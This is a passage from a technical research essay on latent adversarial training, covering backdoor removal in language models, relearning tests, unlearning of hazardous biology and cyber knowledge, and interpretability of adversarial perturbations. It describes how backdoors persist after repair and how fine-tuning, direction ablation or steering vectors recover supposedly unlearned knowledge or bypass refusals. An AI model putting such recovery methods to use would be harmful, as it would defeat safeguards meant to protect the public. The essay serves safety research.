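The CalatheaOrnata model's reward with the trigger rose from −12.83 to 2.71, close to its reward of 2.79 without the trigger. An odd string in the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily lower the reward, which makes it harder to attribute the gap of 3.95 for ILoveAppleJuice to that effect.

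A perturbation added at layer 9 imitates the trigger's effect without involving the layers that normally produce it. The method trains the later layers to ignore this perturbation but, like LAT without reconstructions, doesn't directly train the model to stop representing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues don't report probing the repaired models, so their results are also compatible with erasure.

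The method also depends on what the defender counts as bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues note that it may fail if the attacker's goal is very different, for example if the backdoor makes the model produce particular web links but the defender trains only against harmful answers.

### A formal definition of complete removal

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, define complete removal by comparison with a clean model that learned only the normal task. If f_c is the clean model, f_u the repaired one, X_c the ordinary inputs and X_b the inputs with the trigger, then removal is complete when

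f_u(X_c) = f_c(X_c) and f_u(X_b) = f_c(X_b)

One analysis treats the normal task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks that a network learns in sequence. A good repair makes the network forget the second task and keep the first. Using an approximation in which the network's output changes linearly with its weights, the analysis derives that the repair should change the weights in the direction opposite to the backdoor's change and perpendicular to what the normal task taught.

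They also derive that the adversary's altered inputs should set off the backdoor in the backdoored model, while a clean model should still classify them correctly. By analogy, LAT's perturbations should change the activations in the same way the trigger does. LAT may have worked less well on ILoveAppleJuice because the adversary found easier ways to produce harmful replies than the one this trigger uses, though nobody has tested this.

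The theory covers classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues extend their method to multimodal models. The theory needs some changes for chat models, because an attacker may want a range of behaviours instead of one wrong label, and a defender rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison. Kim and colleagues use a more practical target for language models, in which replies to triggered prompts should match the backdoored model's replies to the same prompts without the trigger. The ILoveAppleJuice model clearly fails this standard after LAT. The CalatheaOrnata model repaired by Zeng and colleagues comes close, as far as average rewards can show.

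Both definitions compare outputs, so a model can meet them and still contain most of the backdoor. In the toy model, the disconnected version and the raised-threshold version both ignore the trigger completely, but misbehave again after one step of fine-tuning.

The same problem led Zhu and colleagues to look for a stricter account. They took backdoored classifiers that had been repaired by three leading defences, including a form of adversarial training, and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data with a small number of poisoned examples. The attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases. This fine-tuning largely failed to implant the backdoor in clean models, so the repaired classifiers had evidently kept something that clean models lacked. The comparison with clean models is essential because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples.

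Nobody appears to have published this relearning test for a chat model after LAT has removed its backdoor. It would require the repaired model, a similar model that never had the backdoor, and a new trigger that neither had seen. If the repaired model relearned the old trigger much faster than it learned the new one, part of the backdoor had survived, and probes and patching could then show which part.

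## Unlearned knowledge: deleted or obfuscated?

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon or the contents of a copyrighted novel. Developers use a forget set of text on the topic to remove and a retain set of text the model should still handle normally. They often measure the result with WMDP, a public test that uses 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

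A model that scores low on tests of the knowledge it was trained to unlearn may still contain some of it, and a little more training may bring it back. The same may be true of a backdoor whose trigger has stopped working. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly for knowledge than for backdoors, and some of the tests included models trained with LAT.

### Three outcomes and how to test for them

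Suppose a model answered a question correctly before unlearning and answers it wrongly afterwards. There are three possibilities:

- Suppression: the model's activations still carry the answer, but it no longer reaches the output. To test for this, read the answer from the activations.
- Obfuscation: the activations no longer carry the answer, but the weights still store it. To test for this, undo the blocking without teaching the answer, for example by ablating a direction or fine-tuning on unrelated text.
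- Deletion: the weights no longer store the answer. To test for this, retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and check that the knowledge returns no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

Many papers also use "obfuscation" to mean suppression. Suppression is a particular risk for methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene only while the model runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, lists input corruption and activation editing among these methods and warns that they may hide the output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

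Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of deletion. Let θ be the weights after the original training, U the unlearning process and Y the answer to a question. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned different weights, but after complete unlearning nobody could tell from the weights which date was correct. The definition covers only facts that a person couldn't guess from general knowledge.

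Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers try to recover the answers instead. As with backdoors, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover them means little without a clean model for comparison. Some methods also make fine-tuning slower without removing any knowledge.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts the model was trained to forget into two groups, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. Any accuracy above chance on the second group must come from information that was still in the weights.

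### Gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breakers

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, usually with a second term that protects everything else:

loss = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

The first term can fall without limit, which can severely damage the model's general abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced it with the away loss they used for refusals, −log(1 − P), where P is now the probability of each token in the forget set. To add LAT, they had the adversary search for a disturbance that makes the forbidden text more likely, and trained the model to keep the text unlikely despite it.

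Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations at one chosen layer. If h is a token's current activation, h₀ its activation in the original model, and u a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, then

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

The first term pulls every activation on forbidden text toward the same meaningless point, c·u, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Sheshadri and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1200. If u were (0.6, 0.8, 0), for example, the target point would be (3.9, 5.2, 0). A forbidden token with activation (5, 5, 1) would add 1.21 + 0.04 + 1 = 2.25 to the loss, and one with activation (0, 1, 2) would add 36.85. After successful training, both activations are close to (3.9, 5.2, 0), so later layers receive nearly the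 same input for both tokens. In the LAT version, the adversary perturbs activations just before this layer to recover the forbidden text, and training pulls the perturbed activations toward c·u.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, move activations differently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part objective that preserves activations on harmless text and makes activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. For example, (5, 5, 1) could become (1, −1, 0), since their dot product is 5 − 5 + 0 = 0. The training adjusts small matrices added to six layers, spaced evenly from layer 5 to layer 30. In the paper's version with LAT, an adversary disturbs the same six layers and takes four gradient steps for each training step.

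### Does RMU obfuscate by design?

RMU's loss depends on the model's activations and doesn't refer to the stored facts. Sheshadri and colleagues trained only three adjacent layers, as the original method does, and only the modules in them that process each token separately. Unlearning leaves all the other weights unchanged, so any fact stored elsewhere is still there. Training might overwrite facts stored in those three layers, but only as a side effect. Adding LAT doesn't change this, because it trains the same weights.

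The circuit-breaker objective also permits obfuscation. For example, rotating a two-dimensional activation from (a, b) to (−b, a) makes it perpendicular to the original, as the objective requires. But the new activation contains the same information, and a later layer could recover the original by reversing the rotation.

Gradient ascent acts on the facts, because the model has to stop predicting them, but it can reach a low loss while barely changing what the model stores. Suppose a model knows 1,000 forbidden facts, and the correct answer to question i beats the alternatives by a score of aᵢ + s. The strength of the stored fact is aᵢ = 3, and s = 0 is a switch that responds to the topic and so affects all the answers.

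Training reduces every lead to 0. Each fact's loss changes its own aᵢ, but all 1,000 losses change s, so s moves 1,000 times as far as any aᵢ. By the end, s is about −2.997 and each aᵢ is still about 2.997, so the model answers at chance but still stores 99.9% of each fact.

Now someone retrains the model on ten of the facts until each of them has a lead of 3 again. The switch moves ten times as far as each of those ten aᵢ, so it supplies 10/11 of the change. The other 990 facts, which were not used in the retraining, regain a lead of 2.73.

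An adversary with a limited budget doesn't necessarily prevent this. If it can raise the switch's signal by 1, training has to bring aᵢ + s + 1 down to 0, and does so mostly by lowering s to about −4. Once the adversary is removed, the lead is −1 instead of 0. The switch is stronger, and the facts are almost as intact as before. We would then expect a model unlearned with LAT to start lower than one unlearned without it, regain about as much from the same small amount of retraining, and end lower.

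Real models don't add up scores this neatly, and they may have many partial switches. But the example shows why hiding a thousand facts can be easier for gradient descent than deleting them.

### Recovering knowledge without teaching it

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. One had undergone RMU and another negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent that trains the model to disprefer the correct answers. For comparison, they trained the third with DPO to refuse questions on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

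| Measurement | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answer read from a middle layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.9 to 2.4% of weights removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Directions removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
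| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The second row uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions as if that layer were the last. It recovers many correct answers from the DPO model, so DPO at least partly suppressed the knowledge. It recovers almost nothing from the RMU model. Yet removing one direction per layer from the RMU model's activations, without changing any weights, restores its full original accuracy. This intervention can't teach the model anything, so RMU had obfuscated the knowledge.

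NPO was more robust, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in it, but it reduced the model's general ability more than RMU did. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples also fully restored the dangerous knowledge for all three methods. NPO seems to have made the knowledge harder to access without deleting it.

Deeb and Roger found much the same with their split-facts test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They unlearned facts with RMU, with gradient ascent plus a retain term, and by training on wrong answers. They then retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They report

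recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities mostly intact. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 70.4%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

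Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect hidden facts. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised it to 83% on the others. The test could still miss facts that a model hides one at a time in different places, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove deletion.

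Neither group tested a model unlearned with LAT.

### Unlearning with LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter books. An existing method rewrites the books with generic names and events, then fine-tunes the model on the result. They added an away loss on the original books and, in the LAT version, an adversary that makes the original text more likely.

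GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of prompts about the books. A continuation scored 1 if it contained something unique to Harry Potter that was not in the prompt, 0.2 if it contained something typical of the books' themes, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores.

| Prompt | Original model | Unlearning without LAT | Unlearning with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
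| With a plea for help remembering the books | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| With a plot summary | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| With the first lines of the first book | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

LAT cut the remaining familiarity by about half in the second test and by about two thirds in the first and third, at some cost to general knowledge. The difference in the last row is well within the margin of error. A second version of the experiment trained small added matrices instead of the full weights and scaled the adversary's limit to how much activations normally vary in each direction. There, LAT had almost no advantage. With the plot summary, for example, the score was 0.130 without LAT and 0.119 with it. All of these tests use prompts, so they measure how well the model keeps its knowledge out of its replies. They can't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

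The WMDP experiments on Zephyr include a relearning test. After unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on two random examples from the forget set, measured its accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and kept the highest score. Two examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so a large gain must come mostly from knowledge the model already had.

They summarize the result as the share of the lost accuracy that relearning restores:

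gap closed = (after relearning − after unlearning) / (original − after unlearning)

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two of the comparisons show what lies behind these averages.

| Method and topic | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Regained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 points | 102% |
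| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 points | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 points | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 points | 35% |

On cybersecurity, RMU rose from 0.284 to 0.350 and RMU with LAT rose from 0.244 to 0.310, so both regained 6.6 points. The LAT version closed a smaller share of its gap only because that gap was larger (0.432 − 0.244 = 0.188, compared with 0.148). On biology, the gradient ascent model with LAT regained more points than the one without, but still closed a smaller share of its gap. The LAT models started lower, regained about as much and ended lower, as expected from the switch example.

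Final accuracy indicates the risk better than the share of the gap closed, because it measures how much knowledge an attacker ends up with. It was lower with LAT in all four combinations of method and topic. The other two were RMU on biology (43.0% with LAT, 50.3% without) and gradient ascent on cybersecurity (40.0% with LAT, 42.2% without). With three training runs per method, none of the four differences reaches two standard errors, but they would be unlikely to all favour LAT by chance. So LAT probably makes relearning less effective, at least for an attacker who stops after 20 steps on two examples.

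The gradient ascent model with LAT rose from near chance to 55.4% on biology after seeing two documents, so most of the knowledge it appeared to have forgotten was still in its weights, not deleted.

### Stronger attacks and a control

Other tests of LAT-based unlearning have given mixed results. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) proposes a similar method, latent adversarial unlearning, and tests it with strings of tokens optimised to bring back the forgotten knowledge. Models trained to unlearn without an adversary recovered nearly twice as much of that knowledge as models trained with one. But the attacks change only the input text, and the experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning the model would bring the knowledge back.

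Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, then attacked each resulting model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed the input, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it for at most 16 steps. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions under the most successful attack of each kind.

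| Model | No attack | Best attack on the input | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Here the LAT version of RMU started and ended higher than plain RMU, the opposite of what Sheshadri and colleagues found. Tampering closed 84% of its gap, since (64 − 32) / (70 − 32) = 0.84, compared with 70% for plain RMU. The two models regained about the same number of points, 32 and 31, but LAT had moved the starting point in the wrong direction.

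LAT's benefit to unlearning does not seem to be reliable, but this result doesn't show that LAT makes unlearning worse. The 7-point difference after tampering is about the size of the standard errors Sheshadri and colleagues reported for RMU on biology, and Che and colleagues don't give standard errors for this comparison. The two teams also used different models, which may have needed different settings. Inexperience with LAT or hostility to it is unlikely to explain the different results, because the teams overlap and include researchers who helped develop the method.

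The strongest attacks reversed more than 30 points of the apparent forgetting for every method that preserved the model's general ability. One gradient step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR, the exception, trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model often couldn't write fluently.

None of these tests includes a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on data with documents related to biological threats removed and the other on the unfiltered data. They then applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT, and attacked all the models.

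The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topic, which the researchers estimate is more than ten times what existing post-training methods can withstand. Circuit breakers performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, although LAT gave more protection against some attacks on the input.

A second attack better tests whether the knowledge was deleted. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, but the circuit-breaker models, including the one trained with LAT, quickly began to answer correctly again. These articles teach very little of the tested material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is direct evidence of obfuscation in a model trained with LAT, although it comes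 from only one way of combining LAT with unlearning.

The circuit-breaker models did slightly worse than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but slightly better when the researchers removed the list of options and scored each answer separately. A model that doesn't know a subject can still rule out silly options. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, though O'Brien and colleagues excluded the easiest questions to guess from their tests. A model that scores below one that never learned the subject has therefore probably lost some of its ability to answer, and may still have the knowledge.

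When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could usually find it, but the circuit-breaker models resisted answering. Forgetting a fact shouldn't stop a model from reading it in the prompt, so circuit-breaker training must have disrupted how the model processes the whole topic. That can be useful, because filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using dangerous documents that someone gives it. The two defences worked better together than either did alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

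Studies from 2026 haven't overturned this view. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion of Łucki and colleagues that current methods mostly obfuscate knowledge. *KUDA* (2026), which also unlearns by moving activations, reports little recovery when attackers try to detect whether a text was in the training data, use special prompts, or round the weights to lower precision. None of these attacks involves fine-tuning, which has been the most effective attack on earlier methods.

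### Could LAT delete knowledge?

The case for deletion borrows an argument that Sheshadri and colleagues make about harmful behaviour. Applied to knowledge, the argument is that if the adversary can always switch the knowledge back on, training has to weaken the knowledge itself. In the switch example, an adversary that could cancel s at any strength would leave training with only the aᵢ to change. LAT's adversary has a size limit, so it forces deletion only if the model can't build a switch stronger than that limit without damaging other abilities.

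An observation by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that a stronger adversary may not make training delete knowledge. When they placed the adversary one layer earlier in RMU, they had to reduce its size limit because the model otherwise failed to unlearn. Training could not block the adversary's access to the facts, and it did not delete them instead. This may only reflect the design of RMU, which trains three layers and has no loss term for deleting facts. The same experiment with gradient ascent, which can change stored facts throughout the network, would be a fairer test.

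LAT's adversary also differs from a fine-tuning attack. It perturbs the activations at a few layers by a limited amount, while fine-tuning changes the weights and can shift the activations at every layer. An adversary that perturbs the weights during training would resemble the attack more closely. TAR does something like this, and O'Brien and colleagues describe circuit breakers with LAT as a similar algorithm with a different kind of attacker. The 2026 survey covers another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to keep forgetting when its weights change slightly. Such methods aim to make forgetting harder to reverse, but hiding the knowledge better, without deleting it, can also achieve this.

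The best evidence that fine-tuning can delete facts comes from facts that the model learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then used the same unlearning methods as before. After retraining on some of the birthdays, the recovery rate for the others was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers. It was still high for RMU. A control model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored 90%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 31.5%, almost the same as the control.

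Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, in a way that is easier to reverse, but they tested only this one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, experiments that teach a model facts and then remove them will make unlearning look better than it is for knowledge from pretraining. LAT would also be more likely to delete private records learned in recent fine-tuning than dangerous biology learned from many pretraining documents.

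## Whether the disturbances found during training mean anything to a person

Latent adversarial training prepares a model only for the disturbances that its adversary finds. If a disturbance makes the model process a dangerous request as part of a story, training teaches the model to refuse even when it represents the request as fiction. A person can then describe what the training covered. If the disturbance is instead a mixture of thousands of tiny changes, a person can say only that the model withstood attacks up to a certain size.

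As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an inspection of LAT's own disturbances. The closest work is by Abbas and colleagues, who examined the trained model's refusal direction and described the disturbances only as noise. The evidence below is therefore indirect. Much of it comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers have found some of these vectors with the same kind of gradient search that LAT uses, and have examined their effects.

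### Separate, shared and fixed disturbances

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) writes LAT's disturbance as δ(x), meaning that the adversary optimises a new one for every input x. With a 50-token prompt, four disturbed layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the adversary can adjust 819,200 numbers to fit one prompt. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor method looks for one disturbance that works on every prompt and adds it to five tokens at one layer, so it can adjust at most 20,480 numbers. ReFAT has none to adjust, because the difference in means fixes the direction.

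An invented example shows what the extra freedom buys. Suppose a model's refusal leads the harmful answer by 2. Moving the activation by 1 against the refusal direction cuts the lead by 1. Moving it by 1 along any of the 4,095 other perpendicular directions, in whichever sense helps the adversary, cuts the lead by only 0.05. The most that a disturbance of length 1 can achieve is

√(1² + 4,095 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.35

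The adversary makes the model comply by moving the activation about 0.30 against the refusal direction and 0.015 along each of the others. None of the 0.015 changes matters on its own, and nobody could name the combination. A disturbance of length 1 along the refusal direction alone would leave refusal ahead of compliance by 1.

Suppose that whether each small change helps or hurts varies randomly from prompt to prompt. A disturbance shared by 100 prompts then can't benefit from most of the tail, because the small effects largely cancel.

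| Disturbance of length 1 | Average cut in the refusal's lead | Share of squared length along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each prompt | 3.35 | 9% |
| Shared by 100 prompts | 1.05 | 91% |
| Refusal direction itself | 1.00 | 100% |

The shared disturbance is easier to name but much weaker, so it would need a larger size limit to give the model an equally hard test.

Sharing one disturbance across prompts removes only the parts that are specific to a prompt. If the small effects in the example had the same sign for every prompt, a shared disturbance would use all of them and be just as hard to describe. It could also rely on something incidental that the prompts have in common, such as being phrased as commands. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks "may be more interpretable" and might better target the main mechanisms behind bad outputs, but they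 did not test this.

Labunets collected the gradient updates that push activations toward a refusal, which give some idea of how much a shared disturbance could have in common with the refusal direction. An untargeted adversary that starts from zero would take its first step in roughly the opposite direction to these updates. At layer 7 of a 16-layer model, the leading component of the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their mean and 0.56 with the refusal direction, across seven datasets. The updates therefore had a strong shared direction, but the refusal direction accounted for only about 31% (0.56²) of its squared length. These are single gradients, whereas a finished LAT disturbance is built up over several steps and may point in a different direction.

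Targeted adversaries have another way to succeed without using a general concept. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that an attacker who controls only a few activation dimensions can make a model produce long, specific outputs. A targeted adversary could therefore lower its loss by more or less dictating the harmful answer in its training example, just as it could by weakening whatever makes the model refuse in general.

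### Four checks

To find out what LAT's disturbances contain, researchers could save them at several points during training, for a few hundred prompts outside the training set, and run four checks. Each check needs control vectors of the same length as the disturbances. Random vectors are the obvious choice, but they are easy to beat, as in Yu and colleagues' ranking of ablation.

**Does the disturbance align with a nameable direction?** Take a set of k directions with agreed names, such as refusal, harmfulness and fiction. Make them perpendicular to one another with length 1, and compute

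named share = ((r₁ · δ)² + … + (rₖ · δ)²) / ‖δ‖²

With ten named directions in 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has an average named share of about 0.24%. The second step is to keep only the named part of the disturbance, scale it up to the original length, and test whether it still brings out the harmful answer. This matters because, as the example shows, a disturbance can have a measurable named share and still get most of its effect from the rest.

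A disturbance may be meaningful even if named directions account for little of it, because later layers may treat very different vectors alike. Researchers have found hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code. When they added such vectors at layer 8, the resulting activations at layer 16 were nearly parallel. So the check should also compare how the disturbance and the named directions shift activations a few layers later.

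Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour alone can never determine a unique steering vector. A small disturbance δ to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately Jδ, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each score to each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector does not change the output under this approximation. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same effect.

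This argument applies less to LAT's disturbances than to steering vectors computed as averages. The gradient that the adversary follows is a combination of the rows of J, so while the approximation holds, a search that starts from zero never moves in a direction that J maps to zero. Such movement would also use up part of any size limit without any effect. We therefore expect an optimised disturbance to consist mostly of directions that the later layers respond to, though ordinary text may never produce them in the activations.

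Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat models. For each trait, they computed one vector as a difference in means and another as the direction in which activations vary most. The two versions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

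This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test compares the two vectors with each other, so it would also pass if neither had much effect. The two vectors in the most striking pair, for sentiment in Llama, point in partly opposite directions but have nearly the same effect, as we would expect if both were weak.

Running δ through a sparse autoencoder and reading off the active latents is a misleading way to find out whether δ consists of a few features. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) encoded a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from layer 14 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, then encoded a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both, and the top latent's activation was 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

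An encoder adds a fixed offset to each latent, which suits activations of ordinary length. A steering vector is much shorter, so the offsets outweigh it. Scaling the vector up doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations also contain components that are present for every prompt, and taking the difference between activations removes them. LAT's disturbances probably have the same problem, since they are also changes to activations rather than activations.

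The other fault is that latent activations can't be negative. Of the latents that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that showed less of the behaviour. A steering vector should push these down, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero. It can also produce false positives, as in one case where a push against one latent appeared as a push toward another. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.82.

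A better procedure is to encode the activation with and without the disturbance and subtract one result from the other. Mayne and colleagues suggest this for pairs of prompts but leave testing it to later work. It suits LAT well because each disturbance comes with the activation it disturbs. With the four-latent autoencoder from the first section, the activation (3, 4, 2) gives (5, 2, 0, 0). The disturbance (0, 0, −1.5) moves the activation to (3, 4, 0.5), which gives (5, 0.5, 0, 0). The second latent falls by 1.5, whereas encoding the disturbance alone would give four zeros.

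The researchers would then rebuild a disturbance from the few latents that changed most and check whether it still brings out the harmful answer. This may well fail, because earlier studies often found that steering vectors rebuilt by autoencoders lost much of their effect, and a disturbed activation may be unlike anything the autoencoder saw in training. The autoencoder-based jailbreak defence discussed earlier often had to change tens to hundreds of latents, so a few may not be enough to reproduce the disturbance's effect.

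One way to interpret the disturbance δ is to apply the logit lens to it at a late layer and list the words whose scores rise and fall most. Even a readable list could reflect poorly on the method. A targeted adversary optimises for a particular compliant reply, so the top words may simply be the opening words of that reply. For an untargeted adversary, they may be fragments that lead to gibberish. The list is less reliable at early layers, because later layers transform the disturbance before it affects the output.

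**Does a disturbance produce one coherent behaviour on other prompts?** A LAT disturbance has a different vector for each token, so it doesn't fit a prompt of another length. Researchers could average the vectors, rescale the result to the original magnitude, and add it to every token of 100 unrelated prompts. One person would read the replies and write a short description of the effect, without seeing the original prompt. A second person would use only that description to pick the disturbed reply from pairs of disturbed and undisturbed replies to new prompts. If the second person were right well above half the time, that would show that the disturbance has an effect people can put into words. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same magnitude would show whether any change of that size has such an effect.

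### Optimised steering vectors

There is some evidence only for the fourth check. In an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, a gradient search produced 32 perpendicular steering vectors from a single request for bomb-making instructions. The search optimized each vector, at a fixed length, to change the later layers' activations as much as possible, without a target answer. This makes it similar to LAT's adversary without the training that follows.

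Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but four made the model answer. With two of these, the model set its answer in a fantasy game, Dungeons & Dragons for one and Minecraft for the other. The Minecraft vector had the same effect on unrelated prompts. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in the game. The other two vectors weakened refusal more generally, and subtracting them made the model refuse some harmless requests. Random vectors of the same length mostly caused small changes in wording.

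This is good evidence that an optimised vector can mean something to a person even if the search used only one prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens in LAT. The researcher read the replies to all 32 vectors and followed up the four interesting ones. The search also added the same vector to every token and rewarded any large change, whereas LAT's adversary can tailor its disturbance to each token, and the targeted form optimises for one particular answer.

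A vector that works on many prompts can still depend on their surface form. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a steering vector trained on 48,000 examples of a numerical task with four integers as input. The vector, 2,048 numbers added at layer 14, worked on new inputs in the same format but failed when the researchers wrote the same integers as English words. This vector would look coherent on the fourth check if the test prompts used the original format.

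The vector from one prompt probably carried over to other topics because the Qwen model could already talk about Minecraft, and the vector only had to switch that on. The vector in *Beyond Owls* came from 48,000 examples but did not survive a change of format, probably because it had to make the model do something new. LAT's adversary is closer to the first case, because the model can usually already produce the harmful answer. Some of LAT's disturbances could therefore plausibly switch on general behaviours, at least early in training.

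Each update makes the model resist the disturbances the adversary has just found, so later in training the adversary might have to rely on combinations that are harder to name. There is also reason to expect the opposite, because attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers tend to look more meaningful to people than attacks on ordinary ones. Running the same search on a model before and after LAT and applying the four checks to both sets of disturbances would show which happens.

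### Limiting the disturbance to the natural spread of activations

Developers can restrict the search to more natural disturbances instead of inspecting what it finds afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in the second version of their Harry Potter unlearning experiment, where LAT had almost no advantage. They point out that activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a limit that treats all directions alike is arguably unnatural.

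They apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions p₁, p₂, … along which activations vary most, to activations on the Harry Potter text and on the rewritten generic text. With sᵢ as the standard deviation of the activations along pᵢ, a disturbance under the new limit has the form

δ = a₁s₁p₁ + a₂s₂p₂ + …, with a₁² + a₂² + … ≤ ε²

The adversary optimises the coefficients a₁, a₂, …, each of which counts standard deviations. This space is called whitened because dividing by the standard deviations makes the spread equal in every direction. Suppose s₁ = 10, s₂ = 0.5 and ε = 1. The adversary can move the activation by up to 10 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. Without whitening, a limit of 1 would allow only a tenth of a standard deviation along the first direction but two along the second, where the activation would start to look unusual.

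Sheshadri and colleagues hoped this would make the adversary work with coherent features that preserve the meaning of the text but stop the model from recognising it as Harry Potter. The table gives their results on the Llama 2 chat model. It uses the same familiarity scores as the main experiment, so lower is better except in the first row.

| Measurement | Original model | Unlearning without LAT | Unlearning with whitened LAT |
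|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.467 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Familiarity, plain prompt | 0.533 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Familiarity, Spanish | 0.683 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Familiarity, plea for help | 0.463 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Familiarity, plot summary | 0.575 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Familiarity, first lines of the book | 0.705 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

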